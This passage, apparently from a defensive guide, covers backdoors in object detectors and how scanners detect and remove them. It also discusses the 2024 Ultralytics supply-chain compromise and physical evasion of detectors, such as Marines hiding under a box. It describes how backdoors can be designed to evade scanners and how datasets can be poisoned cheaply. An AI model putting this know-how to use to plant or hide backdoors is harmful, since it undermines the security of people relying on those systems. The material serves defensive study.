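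The search assumes a small trigger that looks much the same each time, and an attacker can design a backdoor to evade it. Researchers in the programme designed GRASP, a way of planting a backdoor that changes how the model responds to images close to the trigger. The trigger still works, but the gradients the scanner follows no longer lead to it.

### How ODSCAN scans an object detector

Trigger inversion is much harder for object detectors than for image classifiers, which give one answer per image. *ODSCAN*, a 2024 paper by one of the TrojAI teams (Cheng, Shen and colleagues), describes the problem for SSD, an older detector. For a 300-by-300-pixel image, SSD produces 8,732 candidate boxes. It then discards those with low confidence and those that largely duplicate a better box, which leaves about eight on a typical COCO image. Someone scanning the model doesn't know which of the candidates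 an attack would affect, which class it would change them to, or where in the image the trigger belongs.

ODSCAN reduces this search in several steps.

ODSCAN works on the candidate boxes before the discarding stage, where confidence changes smoothly as the patch changes. The discarding stage makes yes-or-no decisions, so a small change to the patch usually has no effect on the final output and gives the scanner no indication of how to adjust the patch.

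It also treats "background" as a class. A backdoor that hides people then counts as changing "person" to "background", and one that shifts a box counts as changing the original box to background and a nearby background box to the object. The same search can therefore cover all of these attacks.

**Choosing pairs of classes.** COCO's 80 classes give 6,320 ways to change one class into another, not counting background. To narrow these down, ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects of each class, records how much the model's scores for every other class rise, and keeps the five pairs with the largest increases. This works because a backdoor makes one class easier to change into another, so even a random patch may partly shift the model's scores toward the target class.

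In the warm-up stage, ODSCAN places a patch on or beside an object for each pair and adjusts it to raise all the nearby candidate boxes' confidence in the target class. It doesn't search far from the object, because distant triggers had little effect in most of the models the team examined. In the paper's example, a few boxes had somewhat higher confidence in the target class than the rest after about 20 rounds.

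**Concentrating on the promising boxes.** ODSCAN then multiplies each box's contribution to the loss by the model's current confidence that the box belongs to the target class:

loss = Σ *B*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ

*L*ᵢ is the classification loss for box *i*, *c*ᵢ is that confidence, and *B*ᵢ is positive or negative depending on whether the box is in the right area. Boxes that barely respond to the patch soon stop mattering. In the example, the loss fell slowly during the warm-up and then dropped sharply once this weighting began.

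Some backdoors respond only to an exact trigger, and an unrestricted search tends to produce a scattered pattern that doesn't activate them. ODSCAN therefore searches only for polygon-shaped patches, each defined by eight numbers, inside a square whose side is usually 5 to 10 per cent of the image's width.

ODSCAN flags a model if the finished patch works on at least 60 per cent of the test images and the model's confidence in the wrong answer is at least 0.8. It checks confidence because patches can also fool clean models. For one clean model from round 13, ODSCAN found a patch that made the model mistake one kind of sign for another 60 per cent of the time, apparently because the two signs looked alike and the patch covered part of the difference. In a comparison of five patches for each type of model, confidence averaged about 0.8 for clean models and above 0.95 for backdoored ones. Because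 the cut-off is about the same as the clean average, some patches for clean models presumably meet the confidence condition.

### What ODSCAN achieved

Cheng and colleagues report evaluating 594 models, 304 clean and 290 backdoored. They report an average accuracy of 0.94, against about 0.61 for scanners they adapted from image classification. Guessing would give about 0.5, since the numbers of clean and backdoored models are roughly equal. The percentages in the main comparison match detecting 123 of 129 backdoored models and wrongly flagging 8 of 136 clean ones, so that comparison seems to use only 265 of the 594 models.

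The contest results are stronger evidence because NIST ran the tests on hidden models.

| Scanner | ROC-AUC, round 10 | ROC-AUC, round 13 |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | 0.951 | 0.926 |
| Best other entry | 0.963 | 0.763 |

According to Reese and colleagues, the entry that narrowly beat ODSCAN in round 10 was a customised version of ODSCAN from the same group. In round 13, ODSCAN had a large lead over every other entry. The best pure weight analysis in that round reached 0.694.

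Round 10 also limited scanning time to ten minutes per model. Three of the adapted scanners took about 50 hours on average because they tried every pair of classes. ODSCAN took between four and seven minutes for detectors trained on COCO. A fourth adapted scanner was about as fast, but its accuracy was only 61 per cent.

For a guarded site, the most worrying backdoors are those that make objects disappear. ODSCAN caught 44 of the 47 in the test. But their triggers were small patches, and it is unclear how well the scanner would handle the T-shirt from Ma and colleagues' experiment. A shirt on someone near the camera can easily be wider than a tenth of the image. The scanner might still find a smaller part of the pattern that triggers the backdoor, such as the bear, but Cheng and colleagues did not test triggers of this kind.

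### A scan that needs facts about the training data

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) describes DistScan, a newer method that doesn't look for a trigger. It relies on the observation that a detector learns the class frequencies of its training data. If 30 per cent of the labelled objects in training were people, roughly 30 per cent of its candidate boxes should have the class "person" before non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards duplicates. A backdoor disturbs these proportions even when no trigger is present.

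DistScan runs the detector on a few hundred clean images and counts the candidate boxes in each class, ignoring those with confidence below 0.0005. It turns the counts into shares, *P*, and compares them with the shares in the training data, *Q*, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they become more different. DistScan flags a model when the result exceeds a cut-off.

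The team tested DistScan on 288 models, 72 of them clean. The backdoors affected the whole scene, for instance by hiding every object or filling the image with false boxes. DistScan's average accuracy was 96.99 per cent. ODSCAN classed every model as clean, so its accuracy was 50 per cent in each comparison of 18 backdoored models with 18 clean ones.

For the main results, the researchers chose each method's cut-off to give the best accuracy on the same models they were testing, which a buyer with one model to check can't do. The groups of clean models were also small. A scanner that flags none of 18 clean models could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 15 per cent. On a further set of attacks and detector designs, including backdoors that target a single class, DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN.

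The two teams' results conflict for one attack, in which the trigger changes every object in the image to the same class. Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN detects this attack with at least 95 per cent accuracy, while Wang and colleagues found that it caught none of the backdoored models. The triggers may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues used varied patterns, including chessboards, and argue that ODSCAN can only reconstruct single-colour patches. Cheng and colleagues did recover more complex patterns, including a traffic sign, but in that test they gave the scanner the target class. Each team was testing its own method, so NIST's results are better evidence for a buyer, although they cover only the attacks that NIST chose.

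DistScan needs the detector's candidate boxes but not its weights. A finished camera product may not expose those boxes. The method also needs the class frequencies of the training data, which anyone can count from the labels if the model was trained only on COCO. If the training data is undisclosed, the buyer would have to ask the seller for the frequencies, and a dishonest seller could run the test first and supply figures that match the model's output.

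The method can't work on a detector with only one class. If "person" is the only class, it makes up 100 per cent of both the training data and the candidate boxes, whether or not there is a backdoor. Many organisations that train a detector for a security camera would want a single-class model.

### Scanners tuned to one round

NIST also tested whether scanners worked outside the round they were built for. It ran each entry from three early image-classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) on the models from the other two. One team's scanner did well on round 3 but poorly on the other two. A team that included Perspecta and Purdue University had several round 3 entries that also worked on round 2, but none that worked well on round 4. Its later entries, built for round 4, did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3, so exposure to more kinds of models did help.

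Some scanners had also memorised their examples. Three of the Perspecta team's early entries in round 4 did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones.

A buyer's detector may differ from the models on which a scanner was tested. YOLO26, for example, came out after the programme had ended, and its design differs from those of the detectors in rounds 10 and 13, so a scanner's published accuracy may not apply to it. A buyer could first test the scanner by planting a few backdoors in copies of a similar model, though this takes skill and covers only attacks the buyer can think of.

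### Natural trojans and false positives

Scanners also flag clean models because of natural trojans, which are exploitable weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout the programme. The sign example above is a mild case, in which a small patch changed one class into another, as a planted trigger does.

Ex-Ray, a method from the team behind ODSCAN, is designed to tell the two apart. It first identifies the internal features that normally distinguish the two classes, such as the symbols on two otherwise identical signs. It then checks which features the suspicious patch changes. If these are largely the same features, Ex-Ray classifies the patch as natural. Adding this check improved existing scanners' accuracy by 2 to 41 per cent, depending on the scanner.

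NIST tried to limit the problem by training accurate models that were hard to fool with adversarial patches. Ordinary developers may take less care over this, so scanners could produce more false positives on commercial detectors than they did in the contest.

Whether a natural trojan counts as a false positive depends on what the buyer wants to know. It is not evidence that anyone tampered with the model, so accusing the supplier would be wrong. But an intruder could still exploit it, so if the patch also works when printed and filmed, the buyer has good reason to reject the detector.

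### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

About half of the models in the TrojAI tests had backdoors. The share among the pretrained detectors that organisations download is unknown but surely far lower, so a scanner's warning about one of these detectors is more likely to be a false alarm than a warning in the tests.

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the result is:

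| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,990 | 10,080 |
| Passed | 10 | 89,910 | 89,920 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, or 0.9 per cent, have a backdoor. With the rates from ODSCAN's main comparison (95.3 per cent of backdoored models caught, 5.9 per cent of clean models wrongly flagged), that share rises to 1.6 per cent.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent for half of the flagged models to be backdoored. Showing that a scanner is this reliable would require testing it on roughly 3,300 clean models without a false positive. NIST made 918 object detectors in the whole programme, and about half of them had backdoors.

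The calculation depends heavily on the starting figure. If a model comes from an anonymous account that has copied a well-known developer's name, the buyer might put the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 10. With the same scanner, half of the flagged models of that kind would then be backdoored. Knowing where a model came from therefore helps the buyer judge how seriously to take a warning.

A second scanner can also help if it works on a different principle. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 7.5 per cent of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. In practice, a natural trojan could easily mislead both scanners.

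### What a pass means

In the table, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000 before scanning. That figure applies only if the attacker did nothing to avoid the scanner. An attacker can download the published scanners and keep adjusting the backdoor until the model passes.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect if certain cryptographic assumptions hold.

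One of their theorems applies to any model, but only when the inspector can't see the weights and can only submit inputs and read outputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that checks whether fine details of the input contain a valid signature and changes the output if they do. An inspector without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone with the weights might notice the added component.

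The other main theorem holds even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data. It covers a narrow class of models, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. To tell the two distributions apart, the inspector would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers assume is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a similar result for simple networks with one layer of random units, under a different assumption.

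If their assumptions are correct, the two theorems rule out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. They don't show that a backdoor activated by a T-shirt could escape an inspector who has the weights. The second theorem doesn't cover modern object detectors, because they train all their layers. The triggers are also precise numerical changes to the input, which a camera's noise and compression would probably destroy.

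### Removing a backdoor

A buyer could also skip the diagnosis and try to clean the model. TrojAI took up this problem when IARPA extended the programme in 2022, partly because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored the attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

*A* is the attack success rate and *C* is the accuracy on clean data, with 0 marking values before treatment and 1 marking values after. Suppose a treatment lowers the attack success rate from 98 to 10 per cent and clean accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent. Its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.85. Even with this high score, an intruder who can try ten times would still have a fair chance of getting through.

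SEAM, one treatment from the programme, retrains the model on clean images with random labels, which damages both the main task and the backdoor. It then restores the main task with a small set of correctly labelled images. The buyer doesn't need to know the trigger. Removing suspicious weights did less well in NIST's image-classification test, with a fidelity of 0.52.

SRI did much better, with a fidelity of at least 0.94, by correcting the model's internal signals as it processed each image. But SRI's system had learned from 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and a typical buyer has no comparable set of models.

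Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a trojan is still an unsolved problem. Treatment usually reduces accuracy, with no benefit if the model was clean, and the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. The removal rounds covered only image classifiers and language models, so there is no comparable measure for object detectors. Anyone with doubts about a free public detector would probably do better to replace it with one from a publisher they trust.

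## The compromised Ultralytics releases of December 2024

A detector comes with ordinary software as well as weights, and scanning the weights does not check that software. In December 2024 an attacker added malicious code to four releases of the Ultralytics Python package, which many teams use to train and run YOLO detectors. These releases reached real users, unlike the backdoored detectors that researchers built. Three of the releases mined cryptocurrency on the user's computer, and the fourth collected data from it.

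### Four releases in three days

Most users install the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software. The times below are in UTC and come from *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), an account of the incident by the security company Snyk.

| Release | Published | Removed | Available for | What the added code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Mined cryptocurrency |
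| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Sent system data to the attacker |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Mined cryptocurrency |

The last column follows *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* by Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), who examined the code. They found that 8.3.45 copied the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and access keys, so it may have done more lasting harm than the miners. Several accounts instead describe all four releases as miners.

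The attacker collected this data through a free web service that kept only the first 100 requests for each operating system, which Schulz and colleagues were able to read. The first request from a Linux computer arrived 51 seconds after 8.3.45 appeared on PyPI, and the Linux record was full 43 seconds later. Of those 100 requests, 44 came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, which often install the newest version of a package without anyone deciding to.

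### A build that added code to clean source

Ultralytics keeps its source code in a public GitHub repository. For each new version, an automated GitHub Actions workflow builds a package from that source and uploads it to PyPI. The workflow reused files from a cache to save time. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the attacker tampered with that cache, so the builds of 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 contained code that was not in the source.

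OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the advisory on the attack, confirms that the public repository never contained the miner. A team reviewing the code on GitHub would have had to download the finished package and compare it with the source to find the miner.

Ultralytics presumably meant 8.3.42 to replace the compromised release before it, but the same build process added the miner again. The attacker uploaded 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI with an API token, a long-lived key that works like a password. PyPI suggests that the token dated from before Ultralytics switched to short-lived credentials and that nobody had revoked it.

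Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had already reported the weakness in the workflow in August 2024. Snyk records that Ultralytics fixed it the same day and reintroduced it ten days later.

### How users noticed

The attack was discovered because cryptocurrency mining uses a lot of processing power. Within three hours of the release of 8.3.41, a user of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. Early the next morning, another user pointed out that the package on PyPI didn't match the source on GitHub, and a third complained that their processor was running at 100 per cent. At 04:00 on 7 December, Khan announced that the two new releases were malicious, but they stayed available for another six hours.

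*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) quotes William Woodruff of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker only wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Malicious code that used little processing power might have stayed in place much longer.

### Malicious code and learned behaviour

Malicious code such as a miner runs on the computer itself, so it can steal passwords even if the detector never processes an image. A backdoor in the weights, such as the T-shirt backdoor, can only change the detector's output. An organisation can recover from malicious code by wiping the computer, reinstalling clean software and replacing any stolen keys, but reinstalling the software does not remove a backdoor from the weights.

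Filming and labeling all its own images does not protect a team from malicious code in the Ultralytics package if it trains with that package. The team may be more exposed than a buyer whose finished camera runs different software.

Malicious code could also create a backdoor in the detector. The training library handles every image and label, so in principle it could remove the boxes around certain people during training while leaving the labels on disk correct. Nobody has reported such code in the December releases, but a high-security site that trained a detector with one of them would be wise to retrain it. OSV also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although Schulz and colleagues describe them as clean.

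Model files can also carry malicious code. Many PyTorch models, including YOLO models from Ultralytics, use the pickle format, which can contain instructions to call Python functions. Opening a malicious file with an unsafe loader can therefore run an attacker's code before the detector processes anything. During the incident, scanners on the model-sharing site Hugging Face flagged several Ultralytics files. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false positives, caused by a harmless instruction to fetch part of the detector, and that the attack involved no malicious model file.

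Weight formats such as safetensors store numbers with their names and dimensions, but no executable code, which largely removes the danger of opening an untrusted file. Using safetensors would not have stopped the miner, which was in the package rather than in a weights file. A detector trained to ignore a T-shirt would also behave the same if its weights were saved as safetensors.

Teams can protect against a bad release by pinning the exact version they install and checking the package's hash, as PyPI advises software publishers to do with their own dependencies. A team that had pinned an earlier version would have received none of the four malicious releases. Waiting a week before installing any new release would also have worked, since each malicious one was available for less than 13 hours, but this delays security fixes and relies on other users to find the problem.

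In March 2026, according to Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026), attackers exploited a similar workflow weakness in one project to steal credentials, then used them to put a backdoor in LiteLLM, a popular package for calling language models.

### Build attestations and model signatures

PyPI had introduced attestations a month before the Ultralytics attack. An attestation is a signed statement of which workflow built a package and from which version of the source. Glenn Jocher, the founder of Ultralytics, said the attack had bypassed this system. Gooding reports that Woodruff disagreed, because the workflow had produced valid attestations for versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and PyPI had verified them correctly. The official workflow had built those packages from the official source, but the attestations didn't cover what was in the cache.

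A tool that required valid attestations would thus have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 but rejected 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which had none. Such a tool would have been hard to use at the time, because only 9 per cent of the 360 most-downloaded packages offered attestations for their latest release. The attestations did help investigators, who could tell from them that the miner had come through the workflow and could focus on the source and the build.

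Model signing applies a similar idea to weights. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The publisher calculates a hash of the model's files and signs the result with a private key. The buyer recalculates the hash and checks the signature. The tool works with any model format, and it would expose a swapped file such as the mismatched one Gu and colleagues found in the Caffe Model Zoo.

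A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the key signed it. Like a hash, it can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted, or one that malicious software added before the file was signed. Sigstore's signing tool is still fairly new, and *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was labelled "alpha" in October 2025.

Developers are extending the signing method to datasets, according to *From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy conference talk. A signature would show that nobody had changed the images or bounding boxes since signing, but not whether the boxes were correct or whether any of the images were taken at night.

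### Bills of materials and dataset documentation

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a product. An organisation with up-to-date inventories could have searched them for the four Ultralytics version numbers and quickly found the affected computers. An inventory, particularly one generated from the clean source, would not have revealed the miner itself.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for AI systems in May. For each model, the list includes the producer, a hash of the weights, and any earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The dataset entries include provenance, content and statistical properties, according to Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems*. Such a record for YOLOE-26 could include the earlier detector that supplied some of the labels. If the statistics included the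 number of boxes in each class, a buyer would also have the figures DistScan needs.

The G7 list is voluntary, and a supplier can fill it in incorrectly. The author's signature shows who signed the document and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the entries are true. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's history without cryptographic verification. AI-specific bills of materials had no formal standard in January 2026, according to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026).

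Including a hash of the training data would make the record more useful. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends referring to datasets this way when the images are too sensitive to share. An auditor who later gained access to the data could check it against the hash to detect whether the supplier had substituted a cleaned-up copy. The auditor would still have to take the supplier's word that the model was trained on the hashed data.

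Dataset documentation describes what the data contains and how people collected it. For a person detector, it might give the height of the cameras, the share of images taken at night, and the rule for labelling people who are partly hidden. These details make it the most useful of these records for finding coverage gaps. But its writers can describe only what they noticed, and a phrase like "varied lighting" could refer to half the images or only a dozen.

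NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model's suppliers know of no compromised data in its training set. This offers only modest assurance, because a supplier could honestly sign the certificate without ever having checked the data.

The guidance is stronger on datasets that consist of web addresses instead of images. If a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the pictures, so later users download images the curators never reviewed. NSA estimates that gaining enough control to poison some datasets costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one of them. Curators can prevent this by publishing a hash of each image for users to check when they download it.

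The guidance recommends that organisations building their own data sign the original files, have each person sign the changes they make, and check the stored data before every training run. These records could reveal that someone had deleted the boxes around people in blue shirts after a review, but not that a labeller had never drawn those boxes.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

Publishing a dataset doesn't prove that a developer trained on it, but cryptographers have been working on ways to prove it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the developer first publishes a commitment, a code that binds them to one dataset without revealing it. The developer then proves that running a stated training procedure on that dataset produced the weights. A buyer can check the proof without access to the images.

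The difficulty is the computing time. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. Suppose an organisation fine-tunes a detector on 2,000 images, in batches of 16, for 50 epochs. At 15 minutes per step, proving all 6,250 steps would take about 65 days. A detector's steps would probably take longer, because a detector has to learn bounding boxes as well as classes.

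Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a language model's score on test data instead. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test, so nobody can tune the model to it afterwards. The main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. This would help a buyer who isn't allowed to have the weights, but it proves nothing about the training data.

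Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, came closer to a practical proof of training data by checking only a random sample of the steps. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data at every update, then repeats some updates to see whether the results match. If it checks each step with probability *p*, and the developer cheated on *k* steps, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

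1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of detection is about 10 per cent for 10 dishonest steps, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. In the fine-tuning example, secretly poisoning 3 per cent of the images, as in the T-shirt attack, would affect about 2,400 steps, so detection would be almost certain. The system increased training time by at most 19 per cent in the team's main tests.

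Those tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, so the method's performance on object detectors is unknown. The fast version relies on a protected program that runs on the developer's own computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, which is a weaker foundation than a purely mathematical proof. The record begins with the weights at the start of the run, so if a team starts from a downloaded backbone, the record won't show what data went into it.

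Even a perfect proof of training would not stop a dishonest supplier from declaring a poisoned dataset and training on it as declared. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes this case from the attacks it covers, and describes the exclusion as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. If a detector was trained on public data, a buyer could also inspect the images and labels. If the data is secret, the buyer would know only that the supplier had used the dataset it committed to.

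Proving that a supplier did not use certain images is harder still. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that hashes match only exact copies, because a small change to a text produces a completely different hash. The same is true of photographs, so a supplier could resize an image by one pixel, train on it, and truthfully report that the original file was not in the dataset.

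## Marines under a cardboard box and tyres on bombers

For six days, a team from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) trained a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and carried it in front of him. The story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst.

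The team made the training footage specifically for this detector, using the same kind of people it would later have to find, and nobody is reported to have tampered with the detector. The gap came from what those people did on camera. A perfect provenance record would have accurately listed six days of walking Marines, but it would not have closed the gap.

### How good the evidence is

Scharre heard the story from Phil Root. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) names Root as the manager of Squad X, the programme that developed the detector. DARPA didn't dispute the story. A spokesperson told Business Insider that it appeared to describe "an early prototype test" and that the next experiment had exceeded expectations in a much harder environment, but gave no figures (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The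 test very probably took place more or less as Root remembers it.

The details are less certain. Task & Purpose says Root set the challenge, while Business Insider says the Marines invented it. Business Insider also couldn't establish when it happened. The two articles explain how five of the eight Marines approached. Neither reports how often the detector found Marines who walked up to it normally that day, so a reader can't rule out some other fault in the prototype. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result doesn't show what AI could do by 2023.

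The sample is also small. If each pair counts as one attempt, the detector missed all six. A detector that misses 61 per cent of such approaches would miss six out of six about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the story is just about compatible with a detector that normally catches more than a third of them.

### Why the detector missed them

Scharre calls the problem distributional shift, meaning that a model has to interpret data unlike its training data. Training lowers the model's loss on the training images but doesn't directly limit its errors on other images. In footage of people walking, an upright outline, a head at the top and two moving legs nearly always appear together. A model can lower its loss by relying on any of these cues, and training on this footage doesn't penalise it for failing to recognise a person who is upside down. Root made a similar point to Scharre, that a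 tank looks the same when it moves but a walking person looks different from a standing one.

The cardboard box is a harder case than the somersaults. A somersaulting Marine is in full view, so training footage of people tumbling would probably have helped. A box can hide nearly all of the person, and "box" would be a correct label for what the camera sees. Any boxes or fir trees in the training footage would have counted as background, so the model would have learned to ignore them. A human guard would be suspicious because boxes don't normally move by themselves. Root also recalled that the two Marines giggled the whole way, which a microphone would have picked up.

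### Tyres on Russian aircraft

In late August 2023, satellite images showed car or truck tyres laid across Russian bombers at Engels-2, an airbase about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95s and three Tu-160s with tyres on top. Ukraine had just modified its Neptune missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official said the missile flies to a set location by GPS, then looks for its target by comparing the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture. Missiles of this type generally abandon the attack if the two don't match, and tyres might change an aircraft's infrared outline enough to prevent a match.

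Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, described the same weakness in trained detectors, which use a different technique from matching against a stored picture. In CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a panel transcript, she says that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aeroplane from above if tyres are put on top of its wings, which she calls a classic unclassified example.

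The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented this as the US military's confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore said less than that. She named no country, model or miss rate, and her remark doesn't rule out the earlier suggestion that the tyres were there to absorb damage from drones.

How well the tyres work is also unclear. The War Zone described their effectiveness as unknown in 2023, and Moore's remark a year later included no measurement. Ground crews have to remove the tyres before every flight, and the rubber would feed a fire. Russia accepted these drawbacks, which suggests that it expected some benefit, but it could have been wrong.

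The Squad X team could have filmed people crawling and tumbling if it had thought of it, but hardly anyone could have collected pictures of bombers covered in tyres before August 2023. If an opponent changes a target's appearance after training, even a very thorough dataset will lack examples of the new appearance.

### An average miss rate and an intruder's choice

The earlier formula for ordinary and difficult scenes extends to any number of scenarios. If *f*ᵢ is the share of people who appear in scenario *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the miss rate there, then

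average miss rate = Σ *f*ᵢ × *m*ᵢ

An intruder who knows the miss rates will choose the scenario with the highest one, so the chance of getting past is

intruder's chance = max *m*ᵢ

Take an invented site where nearly everyone walks upright:

| Approach | Share of people | Miss rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 99% | 2% | 1.98 points |
| Crawling | 1% | 60% | 0.60 points |
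| Everyone | 100% | | 2.58% |

The average miss rate is about 2.6 per cent, but an intruder who crawls has a 60 per cent chance of getting past. That chance does not depend on how common crawling is, so if crawling were ten times rarer, the average would fall to about 2.1 per cent and the intruder's chance would still be 60 per cent.

A developer who tries to improve the average miss rate can easily work on the wrong problem. Halving the miss rate for walkers, from 2 to 1 per cent, lowers the average to 1.6 per cent but doesn't help detect a crawling intruder. Halving the miss rate for crawling lowers the average only to 2.3 per cent, which would look much worse on a leaderboard, but it cuts a crawling intruder's chance of going undetected from 60 to 30 per cent.

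Planning for the worst case may be too cautious, because a real intruder may not know which approach is most likely to work. Someone who picks at random has a lower chance, and a failed attempt may end in arrest. But the Marines' success suggests that the necessary knowledge can be quite modest. They had spent six days making the training footage, so they knew what it contained and could guess what was missing without examining the model's weights. In that respect the gap resembled a natural trojan.

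Training-data documentation that helps a buyer find coverage gaps can therefore help an intruder find them too. An intruder can also rehearse against a public detector, as with printed patches, by running it on a video of a friend crawling. Keeping the weights and footage private prevents this, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who crawls without rehearsing, and crawling is an obvious thing to try.

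### What a test without failures proves

Suppose staff crawl past a camera 30 times and the detector finds them every time. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of *n* detections in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

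| Tests without a miss | Upper limit by the rule of three | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a test of this size for alarms around nuclear sites. Its *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets a goal of 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence, and calls for 30 detections in 30 attempts on each stretch of the perimeter. A 2023 draft revision kept that requirement. The guide mainly concerns microwave beams, buried cables and tensioned wires, with cameras for checking alarms, but the same arithmetic applies to a vision detector.

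If a sensor misses once and engineers find no fault, the guide allows ten more attempts and accepts 39 detections out of 40. This is slightly more lenient than the stated goal, because a sensor that misses 10 per cent of intruders would have about an 8 per cent chance of doing at least that well in 40 attempts, which corresponds to 92 per cent confidence.

The rule applies only to the kind of approach that staff tested. If 300 people walk past without a miss, the miss rate for walking is below about 1 per cent, but the test sets no limit on the miss rate for crawling. Spreading a small number of attempts across all the approaches doesn't solve this. The guide lists walking, running, jumping, crawling, rolling and climbing, so 30 successes divided equally would mean five of each, which is compatible with a miss rate as high as 45 per cent for any one approach.

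The Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly deals with this by telling testers to find the weakest spot on each stretch, work out which approach is most likely to succeed there, and try the hardest approaches most often. It also suggests testing in bad weather. By 1997 its list included rolling, so a tester who followed it would have tried something close to a somersault, but probably wouldn't have tried hiding under a cardboard box.

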